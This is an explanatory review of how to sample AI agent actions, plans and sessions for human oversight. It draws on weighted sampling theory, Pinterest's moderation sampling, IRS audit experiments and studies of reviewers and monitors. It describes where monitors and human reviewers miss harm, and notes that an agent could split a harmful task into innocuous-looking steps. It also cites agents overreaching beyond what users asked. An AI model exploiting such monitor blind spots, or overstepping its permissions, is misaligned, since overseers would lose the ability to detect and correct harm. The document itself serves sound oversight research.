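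Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) apply the same estimator to AI agents in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They simulated four agents whose work a language model judged as a success or a failure, and the judge's error rate depended on the kind of task record it read. Adjusting every agent's score with the same average error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. When people audited a random sample drawn with known probabilities, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. They recommend such audits as the default wherever there is a budget for human review.

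The corrections are noisy, though, which is a problem for an operator who wants a separate estimate for each of many agents or teams. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all the estimates together to learn how large the model's bias usually is. If it is usually small, the method applies only part of each correction. This gives narrower intervals, but each estimate is no longer strictly unbiased, and the method assumes that the agents' biases come from a common distribution.

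### When the uncertainty scores are poor

A monitor's confident errors do not bias the estimate, but they can make it too imprecise to be useful. Suppose the monitor is so sure one of the fleet's harmful high-stakes actions is safe that it predicts nearly zero harm, and the action gets an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000. On average, 999 of every 1,000 samples will miss the action, leaving its harm out of the estimate, and one will include it, adding 100,000 units. This action alone contributes a standard error of about 3,160 units, more than twice the error of a uniform sample of the whole log.

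Zrnic and Candès saw a milder version of this in the Pew data. When they trained the model on only ten responses, targeting its uncertain cases did worse than uniform sampling. They address this by mixing the targeted probabilities with uniform ones. If half the fleet's budget is allocated using the monitor and half uniformly, the inclusion probability of the misjudged action rises from 0.1% to 1.05%, and its contribution to the standard error falls to about 970 units. That is still large, but mixing prevents a confident error from making the estimate arbitrarily bad.

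Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose the mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. They first review some cases to estimate how large the model's errors are, then calculate the variance each possible mixture would give. Because the error estimates may be wrong, they pick the mixture whose variance is lowest when those estimates are off by the worst plausible amount. When there is little evidence that the uncertainty scores predict the model's errors, the method stays close to uniform sampling.

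Another experiment on the Pew survey used a model trained on a small dataset and repeated the sampling 500 times. Targeting by uncertainty gave a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and the size varied much more from trial to trial. The robust version did better than both. In a separate test, it was never worse than either, however much data was used to learn the model's errors. It was also essentially never worse on three text-labelling tasks, where the uncertainty scores were GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own labels.

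Li and colleagues' proof that the robust version is at least as good as both alternatives holds only for large samples, and only if the estimated best mixture approaches the true one. They acknowledge that choosing the plausible mistakes poorly can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it. An operator who finds three harmful actions a day would take a long time to learn where a monitor makes its errors, so a fixed mixture may be more sensible at first.

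Li and colleagues recommend mixing the two probabilities geometrically, by multiplying powers of them together, because this gave the largest effective sample size on the Pew data. But the geometric mixture is zero whenever the targeted probability is zero, so an operator who uses it needs to add a coverage floor separately, whereas a simple weighted average always leaves one.

### Pinterest's daily sample

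The social media company Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. Each post gets a sampling weight:

weight = (views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours posts with many views and posts with high risk scores. The small constant ε is the floor, which keeps every post in the draw however safe it looks. If a new post has no risk score yet, the system gives it a typical one, such as the day's median. A post's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and the estimate counts each sampled post in inverse proportion to that chance.

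In production, Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the underlying rates, so the clearest evidence on precision comes from their simulation, which used 300,000 posts and a budget of 10,000 labels.

| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval | Kish's effective sample size, as a share of the labels |
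|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.85 times as wide as at γ = 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | (the reference) | 43% |
| 2 | | about 15% narrower | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times as wide | about 1% |

Raising the exponent from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. At an exponent of 4, one in five sampled posts was a violation, but the interval was wider than with no risk score because the weights varied too much. A violating post with a risk score of 0.9 is three times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.3 when the exponent is 1, and 81 times as likely when it is 4. At 4, a few low-scoring violations with very large weights dominate each estimate.

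The floor did not prevent this because the simulation set ε to one millionth, which keeps every post's probability above zero but is far too small to keep the weights moderate. Dobi and colleagues advise running a pilot with exponents of 0 and 1, then using the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

The effective sample size from Kish's shortcut was again a poor guide to precision. It fell by more than half as the exponent rose from 0 to 1, even though the estimate became much more precise. It also hardly changed when Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores worse at separating violations from other posts, although the interval widened by 27% and then 63%. For this reason, Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations in the sample. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value throughout, as the theory predicts.

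Pinterest uses the same sample to break its estimates down by country, by the age of the content and by the part of the site where people saw it. The operator of a fleet of agents could do the same by tool, team or agent version, though each part of a small sample gives a much rougher estimate than the whole.

The main difference between Pinterest and a team of human reviewers is scale. Pinterest typically uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, and people check a subsample. This lets it detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. By the same formula, the smallest change in average daily harm that the fleet's 120, 50 and 30 design could reliably detect is about 77%, compared with about 360% for a uniform sample. With 200 reviews a day, a targeted sample would show a near doubling of harm within two weeks, but not a gradual rise.

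### Learning the allocation as reviews come in

The best allocation depends on base rates and model errors that the operator doesn't know at the start. The operator can estimate them from early reviews and adjust the review probabilities as more results come in. The weighted estimate stays unbiased as long as each action's probability depends only on earlier results and is fixed before the draw. Zrnic and Candès repaired their ten-response model this way, by retraining it after every 100 new survey responses. They then needed 30% to 35% fewer responses than with uniform sampling.

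Ye and colleagues study how to divide human labels between many questions, each with its own AI predictions. They define a question's difficulty as the variance that remains after making the best use of the predictions. If the difficulties were known, each question's share of the labels would be proportional to the square root of (importance × difficulty ÷ cost per label). This is Neyman's rule with importance and cost added.

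Their method moves toward that allocation by assigning one label at a time. With n labels, the variance of a question's estimate is its difficulty divided by n, so one more label reduces the variance by roughly the difficulty divided by n². If two questions have difficulties of 4 and 1 and ten labels each, the next label reduces the variance by about 0.04 for the harder question and 0.01 for the easier one. The method gives each label to the question with the largest estimated reduction, after adding a bonus to the estimates for questions with few labels, which may be harder than they seem.

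In a simulation with 100 questions, this matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, it saved at most 4.5%, because the questions varied less in difficulty. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, uniform allocation was more accurate.

That early loss occurs when the first few answers to a yes-or-no question happen to be nearly all the same. The question's estimated difficulty then falls, and the method stops labelling it while the estimate is still poor. This problem would matter even more for harmful actions. On 93% of days, the fleet's 30 low-stakes reviews contain no harmful action, so an adaptive rule without a floor or a large bonus would treat the low-stakes class as safe and move its reviews elsewhere.

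Other tests found modest gains. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* reports that, in a simple simulation, adaptive auditing reduced costs by about 10% compared with a fixed audit rate, with no loss of accuracy. Ameur and colleagues used a random pilot to decide how to allocate a second wave of audits. In their simulation, even the ideal allocation would have reduced the variance by only about 7% relative to uniform auditing. The two-wave method achieved almost none of that reduction with 20,000 agent runs, but most of it with 500,000.

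Adaptive sampling also makes it harder to state how uncertain an estimate is. Ye and colleagues found that their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.4% to 94.8% of the time, but they have no proof that such intervals are valid when earlier labels determine which cases are labeled later. Repeatedly checking the results also makes intervals less reliable, even with a fixed design. Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 agent runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of their simulations, so an operator who watches a dashboard and acts as soon as the interval looks decisive will often be wrong.

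A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals built to be valid at every check at once, held in 99.5% of the simulations. The guarantee requires a known coverage floor, an agent that does not change, and tasks drawn independently. Operators would have to start a new sequence each time they updated the agent.

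## How much detection must be given up to keep a sound estimate?

The best measurement of how much detection must be given up for an unbiased estimate comes from US tax audits. Auditors have examined more than 100,000 randomly chosen returns, so researchers can simulate other ways of choosing returns and see what auditors would have found with each.

### Two kinds of audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two audit programmes. The National Research Program draws returns at random within groups of taxpayers, defined by income and the tax credits they claim, and its auditors check almost every line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The other programme, operational audits, aims to recover money. A formula scores each return by how likely it is to need a significant correction, and auditors mostly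 pick high-scoring returns and look at particular issues.

The IRS uses its random audits to fit the scoring formula for its recovery programme, so cutting the random sample would eventually weaken detection as well as the estimate.

US law requires both kinds of selection for part of this work. The statute covers improper payments, meaning money the government should not have paid out, including some tax credits but not all unpaid tax. For each programme at significant risk, an agency must produce a "statistically valid estimate" of its improper payments or use another method that the White House budget office approves. The agency must also run cost-effective recovery audits in the way that brings the government the "greatest financial benefit". Auditing only the most suspicious payments could satisfy the recovery duty but would not give a valid estimate. Agencies must also set targets for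 reducing improper payments, and they can't tell from the amount they recover whether they have met those targets, because that amount also depends on how many audits they run.

### Nine years of audits, replayed

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS on the random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, about 14,000 a year. They treated these returns as a small population for which they already knew every audit result. For each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from a random 80% of the audited returns (about 11,300). The researchers repeated the nine-year sequence on 20 random subsamples.

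Most real audits take about a year to finish, so the methods received their results late. When a method chose returns for 2008, only the results from 2006 were available. Every method therefore chose at random for the first two years. After that, a random forest model predicted the correction to each return from 500 pieces of information, including every figure the taxpayer had reported. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

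Each method also had to estimate the average correction across all of the year's returns, audited or not. The simplest method, greedy selection, audits the 600 returns with the largest predicted corrections and estimates the average from the model's predictions. It works like a cut-off rule, except that a predicted correction reflects both how likely an error is and how large it would be.

### How the combined method chooses returns

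Henderson and colleagues designed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling to recover money and produce an unbiased estimate from the same 600 audits. It works in five steps:

1. The model predicts the correction for every return.
2. Auditors take the returns with the highest predictions. In the best-performing versions these use 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
3. The method rescales the other predictions and puts returns with similar values into the same group.
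4. For each of the remaining 120 audits, it draws a group at random, with a probability proportional to the group's average rescaled prediction. It then draws a return from that group, giving each return in it the same chance.
5. To estimate the total, it counts each of the 480 top returns once and weights each of the others by one divided by its inclusion probability.

Suppose three groups of 500, 2,500 and 7,800 returns receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the draws, based on their predictions. On average, auditors then examine 84 returns from the riskiest group, 24 from the middle one and 12 from the safest. The inclusion probabilities are 16.8%, 0.96% and 0.15%, so a $1,000 correction adds about $6,000 to the estimated total if the return is in the riskiest group, $104,000 if it is in the middle one and $650,000 if it is in the safest.

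The rescaling controls how strongly the draw favours risky returns. One version sets the weight to e^(α × prediction), with predictions scaled from 0 to 1. If α is 0.1, the highest possible prediction gets only 1.1 times the weight of the lowest, so the draw is nearly even across groups. If α is 5, the highest prediction gets 148 times the weight. A coverage floor sets a minimum share of the draws for each group. With a floor of 2.5%, even the safest-looking group gets at least three of the 120 audits on average.

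Drawing groups first keeps the inclusion probabilities easy to calculate. A return's probability is the number of draws times its group's chance, divided by the size of the group. Other randomized methods don't necessarily allow this. On census income data, the researchers also tried Thompson sampling, the technique Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used to choose tests for an airline agent. When they simulated its choices 1,000 times per round to estimate the probabilities, about 75% came out as zero, which makes weighting impossible.

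### What each method recovered

| Method | Recovered over nine years | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy selection | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Combined method, favouring recovery | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Combined method, favouring the estimate | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
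| 90% greedy and 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 90% greedy and 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the estimate's percentage error across the subsamples. Random selection and the combined method are unbiased in theory. Their small measured biases come from the limited number of runs.

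Greedy selection recovered 3.4 times as much as random selection, but its estimate was off by 16.4% on average. The combined method almost eliminated this bias. It recovered $2.1 million less than greedy selection, a loss of about 5%, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The loss was probably small because the last 120 returns on the greedy list were worth much less than the first ones, and the weighted draw still favoured promising returns.

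Adding a bonus for uncertainty did not help. One method raised a return's score when the trees in the random forest disagreed about it. It recovered $42.4 million with a small bonus and $40.7 million with a larger one, and the bias was about 15% in both cases. The bonus led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom the model's errors were larger, but did not recover more money.

The combined method also worked on the census data without retuning. Its two versions had biases of 0.2% and −1.3%, and achieved 91% and 94% of the best method's reward. *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) later reported a better trade-off between reward and spread from a related approach, although that approach's estimates are only nearly unbiased.

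### What the spread means for a single year

Suppose the true average correction is $1,000 and the combined method's errors follow a bell curve. With a spread of 31%, about two thirds of its estimates would fall between $690 and $1,310, and 95% would fall between about $400 and $1,600. The greedy estimates would vary much less, but they would center on the wrong value.

Average misreporting in the full IRS data rose 26%, from $964 per return in 2006 to $1,218 in 2014. The combined method could easily miss a change of that size, because the difference between two yearly estimates, each with a spread of 31%, has a standard error of about 44 percentage points.

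For a single year, the biased estimates were usually closer to the truth. The root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and spread, was 34.2% for the combined method, 21.5% for greedy selection and 10.5% for the model with a 10% random share. Averaging over several years reduces spread but not bias. If errors are independent from year to year and the biases stay constant, the combined method's average becomes more accurate than that of greedy selection after four years, and more accurate than that of the model with a 10% random share after about 25 years.

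That is a long time for a tax agency, but a company that draws a sample of agent actions every day would have 25 samples in less than a month. The combined method therefore suits agent oversight better than you would expect from the yearly figures, if the agents don't change much over that time.

Sixty random audits a year, a small share of the total, reduced the model's bias from 16.4% to 6.1% and gave up about 5% of the money. Henderson and colleagues could measure the remaining bias only because they knew the correct answer for every return. Without an independent random check, an operator who has reviewed 2% of a log can't tell whether a model's estimate is off by 6% or 60%. The researchers consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses.

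An estimate based only on the random audits is unbiased in theory, but with 60 audits its spread is 37.4%. Raising the random share to 40% reduces the spread to 20.6%, but it also reduces the recovered sum to $33.1 million, 24% less than with greedy selection. The version of the combined method that favours the estimate had a spread of 24.5% and recovered $40.5 million. It might do better if the estimate also used the model's predictions, with the correction that Zrnic and Candès use to keep the estimate unbiased. The researchers left that kind of improvement to future work.

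### A shrinking random sample

The IRS has since moved toward a similar design, largely because it can afford fewer random audits. Its research sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, and to about 4,000 for 2017, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random within groups, giving every return some chance of selection. From the remaining returns, it picked 2,500 that were highly likely to need a large correction. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax gap estimate less certain. Estimates for particular groups lose even more certainty. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the earned income tax credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, but now includes fewer than 500.

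IRS researchers have looked for ways to fill the gap with operational audits, but the IRS does not select those audits at random (Roy, Collins and colleagues, 2022, *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias*). *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) describes the same problem in Italy. The criteria for choosing whom to audit there are confidential, so the researchers did not know how likely any firm was to be audited and could not correct the sample by weighting.

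Recent staff cuts at the IRS could also weaken detection. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports officials' warning that fewer audits may leave too little data to train the models that help choose returns. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) notes that the tax gap estimate for 2023 was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared a year later. If audits recover less money, the public needs such estimates to tell whether people are evading less tax or the IRS is detecting less of the evasion.

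### A combined rule for agent actions

An operator could divide the review budget similarly. Reviewers would read everything on a short mandatory list, such as changes to production databases and large payments. They would spend the rest on a random sample weighted towards risky actions, with a minimum level of coverage for those that look safest. Henderson and colleagues suggest a similar use in content moderation, where a platform wants to remove the worst posts and also know how common violations are.

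The previous section's mix of 120, 50 and 30 reviews a day has a random draw and a floor but no mandatory list. It compares with the three pure rules as follows, at 200 reviews a day for each.

| Rule | Harmful actions found (of 42) | Units of harm found (of 600) | Estimate of the number of harmful actions | Estimate of the total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 0.84 | 12 | Unbiased, standard error 45 | Unbiased, standard error 1,431 |
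| Stakes cut-off | 4 | 400 | High-stakes actions only | High-stakes actions only |
| Uncertainty cut-off | 12 | 156 | Reviewed actions only | Reviewed actions only |
| 120, 50 and 30 mix | 3.0 | 245 | Unbiased, standard error 77 | Unbiased, standard error 307 |

The mix finds 39% less harm than the stakes cut-off, compared with a 5% loss in the tax study. Moving a review out of the fleet's high-stakes class reduces its value for detection by at least 95%.

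The operator can keep more of the detection by moving fewer reviews.

| Reviews of high-, medium- and low-stakes actions | Units of harm found | Loss compared with the cut-off | Standard error of the harm | Standard error of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180, 15 and 5 | 362 | 10% | 498 | 184 |
| 160, 30 and 10 | 323 | 19% | 362 | 130 |
| 120, 50 and 30 | 245 | 39% | 307 | 77 |

Moving 20 of the 200 reviews gives an unbiased estimate of the harm that is nearly three times as precise as a uniform sample's. With that split, it takes about 17 days of averaging daily estimates to bring the error down to a fifth of the true harm, compared with 9 days for the 160, 30 and 10 split and 7 days for the original mix. The 160, 30 and 10 split looks like the best of these compromises for an operator who mainly wants to know the amount of harm, but it is a poor choice for counting harmful actions.

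All three splits draw the high-stakes actions at random. If reviewers instead read the same 120 kinds of high-stakes action every day and never the other 80, they would find as much harm on average, assuming harm is spread evenly. But the estimate would fall short by 160 units, because those 80 kinds would have no chance of review. If a mandatory list covers only part of a class, the rest of that class therefore has to stay in the random draw.

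The fleet takes 200 high-stakes actions a day and has a budget of 200 reviews, so putting all of those actions on the mandatory list leaves no reviews for the random draw. Eighty more reviews a day, or two hours and forty minutes of work, would let reviewers read all 200 high-stakes actions as well as 50 medium-stakes and 30 low-stakes ones. They would find 405 units of harm, and the standard error of the estimated total would fall to 260.

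### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

Tax auditors can use the tax code to express an error in dollars. Nobody has an equally settled way to measure the harm from a deleted branch or a leaked login token, so two reviewers might give the same action very different scores. Even tax auditors overlook so much that the IRS's correction for it raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO.

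Errors are also far more common in tax returns than in the fleet's actions. Nearly half of the random audits in the study found a correction of at least $200, while only 0.42% of the fleet's actions are harmful. The study's 600 audits covered about 5% of the available returns, compared with 2% for the fleet. An operator would therefore see far fewer errors from which to train a model or estimate a total.

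Henderson and colleagues chose their best versions from a grid of 480 settings, using separate subsamples of the same data. An operator with no earlier data would not know which setting to use, and might give up more detection at first. The study also leaves out how taxpayers respond to the audit rule, an omission that matters if the AI agents under review are strategic.

The researchers also capped the largest 1% of corrections at the 99th percentile, a common way to stop a few extreme cases from dominating the results. Without the cap, the estimates would probably have varied more. An operator could use a similar cap to make an estimate of harm vary less, but the estimate would then understate the rare disasters the operator most needs to measure.

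## Should people review single actions, plans or whole sessions?

The rules so far all select single actions, but people can also review whole plans or sessions. A plan is the list of steps an agent proposes before it starts, and a session is everything it does from the user's first request until the work ends. The choice of unit affects which harms reviewers can see and how much they can infer about the actions nobody reviewed.

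### Harm that no single action shows

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to someone outside the company. Each step might pass review on its own, but together they leak data. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and tested several monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. A model that judged each step in isolation detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions increased detection only to 57.9%, and false alarms to 47.1%. Another monitor kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. It detected 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs.

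This comparison favours the running record, because Dhodapkar and Pishori used largely the same rules to label the violations. Those rules also ignored the content of emails, so a properly anonymised summary could count as a leak. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact figures, because nobody can tell that the email is a leak without knowing what was in the file. An agent could exploit this by splitting a harmful task into small steps, but the same harm can also happen unintentionally.

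Reading the whole session supplies the missing context, though it can still be hard to find the step that went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of agent sessions, some safe and some that had become unsafe without any attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe sessions from safe ones, but only 36 at locating each risky step to within three steps and naming the exact type of error. Both scores penalise misses and false alarms. A model like this could help choose which sessions people read, but would be a poor guide to where in a session they should look.

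### The design effect

Reading whole sessions makes estimates less precise, because errors with a common cause come in groups. Prove AI, a company that sells auditing tools, gives the example of a system that misreads the tax field on one supplier's invoices. It will probably make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier.

Let ρ be the correlation between actions in the same session. It is 0 if they are no more alike than actions from different sessions, and 1 if every action in a session has the same value. Suppose reviewers read m actions from a session, and each action's value has variance σ². The sum of the m values has a variance of mσ², plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the session's average:

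variance = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing the number of reviews by it gives the effective sample size. For ten sessions of 20 actions each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 200 reviews therefore provide as much information as about 19 independent actions. The effective sample size would be 103 if ρ were 0.05, and 10 if ρ were 1.

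If each session has 20 actions, the fleet runs 500 sessions a day. With a ρ of 0.5, the 42 harmful actions would come from about four sessions, with ten or eleven in each. Ten random sessions would include at least one of those four on only 8% of days, whereas 200 random actions include a harmful one on 57% of days. Sampling sessions would also raise the standard error of the estimated number of harmful actions from 45 to about 147. But when reviewers did draw a bad session, they would see ten or more related errors together, and probably their cause.

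A uniform random sample of single actions gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate however the errors are grouped, and the standard error is still 45, although Prove AI suggests that grouped errors also undermine such a sample. Grouping does change how an operator should respond. If three of 200 sampled invoices are wrong and all three come from one supplier, checking that supplier's other invoices will help more than enlarging the sample.

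### Drawing sessions, then actions within them

Two-stage sampling is a compromise in which reviewers draw some sessions at random, then some actions within each. An action's inclusion probability is the chance of drawing its session multiplied by the chance of drawing the action once its session has been drawn. If reviewers draw 50 of 500 sessions and read four of 20 actions in each, the probability is 10% × 20%, or 2%.

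All four designs below use 200 reviews and give every action a 2% chance.

| Sessions drawn | Actions read in each | Design effect if ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 50 | 4 | 2.5 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 19 |

The operator can favour risky work at either stage. Suppose sessions that touch a production database have a 40% chance of being selected, and reviewers then sample half the deletions in them and 5% of the other actions. A deletion in one of these sessions has a 20% chance of review and counts as 5 actions, while any other action has a 2% chance and counts as 50. The coverage floor has to hold at both stages.

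Sessions also differ in length. If reviewers read four actions from every session they draw, an action in a ten-action session is ten times as likely to be reviewed as one in a 100-action session. The operator can correct for this by weighting each reviewed action by the length of its session, or can draw sessions with probability proportional to their length, which gives every action the same chance of review.

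The table ignores the time it takes to understand a session. Suppose that takes six minutes, and judging each action takes two more. The number of actions per session that gives the most precise estimate for the time spent is:

m = √[(minutes per session ÷ minutes per action) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With ρ = 0.5 this is 1.7, so reviewers should read about two actions per session. In 400 minutes, the fleet's daily budget, they could read two actions from each of 40 sessions, which gives about as much information as 53 independent actions. If they read whole sessions, they would finish fewer than nine, equivalent to about 17 independent actions. With ρ = 0.05, they should read seven or eight actions per session.

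Spreading reviews thinly across sessions is a poor way to find the three-step leak, because the harm comes from the steps taken together. To estimate how many sessions are harmful, reviewers have to read complete sessions, and each session counts as only one observation. Ten clean sessions rule out only harm rates above 26%. At ten sessions a day, reviewers would need 30 days without finding a harmful session to rule out a rate of 1%. A sensible plan would include a few complete sessions each day and spread the other reviews widely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, similarly recommends reporting violations both by step and by whole run, because an agent can look safe on average while occasionally producing a catastrophic chain of actions.

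### Do people judge plans better than single actions?

A plan is much shorter than a session, and people can read it before anything runs. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic suggests is a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely than single actions.

That may be true, but the figures don't show that people judge plans better. Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans, and a user might reject a safe one because they prefer a different design. A plan also gives people more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 actions, they would object to at least one 39% of the time, even if they were no more careful.

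Other evidence on plan review is discouraging. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or skipped past them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later or could reverse it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. Of those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted a flawed one, depending on the plan. Letting people edit plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality, partly because people spoiled correct plans.

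*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a tool call. For example, a reviewer may carefully check a plan to refund a customer and rightly approve it, but the agent may then enter the wrong amount.

People reviewing completed work can miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check a web-browsing agent's answers. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who approved wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The study was small and used different tasks for each format. In a follow-up with 12 other people, an interface built around the requirements list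 made little difference to accuracy, but made people more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

People can also decide about whole categories of action in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Those who first set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. They set 114 of their 140 rules to have the assistant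 ask each time, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment.

None of these experiments presented the same harms as single actions, plans and whole sessions, so they can't settle which unit people judge best.

### Where errors enter a session

Studies of failed runs suggest that errors tend to occur early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed coding runs by seven models from 2025. A model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked and finalised them. The median run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one case, an agent failed to enter the right folder at step 2, built a website in the wrong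 place and got no error message until step 23.

In the median run, the agent had only one step in which it could still recover, although in 44% of runs it had three or more. A monitor that read partial runs detected only 28.8% of those that were already beyond recovery, even when it was given the task's requirements. Stopping an agent at its first mistake would also interrupt many runs needlessly, because 71% of successful runs contained an error that the agent later fixed. Zhao and colleagues studied failed tasks, which are not necessarily harmful, so the timing of harmful actions may differ.

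In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. A reviewer who saw only the faulty action could easily miss that evidence too. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or a policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would have repeated it. This gives some support for reviewing plans, but nobody re-ran the agents to check whether a different plan would have worked.

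### When a single intervention helps

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that claims about why an agent failed need a controlled replay, in which researchers restore the exact earlier state, change one thing and let the same agent continue. They also need to replay the run without the change, because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck. In *MASIF* (2026), correcting one step rescued clearly more failed runs than plain replay did in four of seven set-ups. In another set-up, plain replay rescued 42.1% of failed runs.

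Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this kind of control on 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office. They chose failures that the agents rarely avoided on a second try. Another model read each failed run, picked a step and replaced the agent's action there. The agent then continued from that step five times. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with replaying the original action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 45.2 points when it could choose the step, but by 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

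Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision. A supervising model saw the run so far before each irreversible action and could intervene once, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the failing runs, the best supervisor raised the success rate by 45.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6, well below its score when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

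These supervisors were models, and people might do better or worse. The arrangement could still suit human reviewers, because they would decide on one action while seeing the session that led to it. But the runs averaged 17 such checkpoints, so a budget of 200 reviews a day would cover only about 12 runs, even if reading the history took no extra time.

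## How do reviewers' own mistakes change the best choice?

Real reviewers miss many of the harmful actions they read, although the fleet example has so far assumed that they recognise every one. The best available measurement suggests that people who approve commands while working miss most harmful actions.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

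The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's monitor blocked 937, or 89%. The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the monitor allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were answering prompts in the middle of other work. Someone whose only job is to audit a log might do much better. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than the deletion of a branch that a colleague still needs. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was answering, since people who approve quickly answer more prompts.

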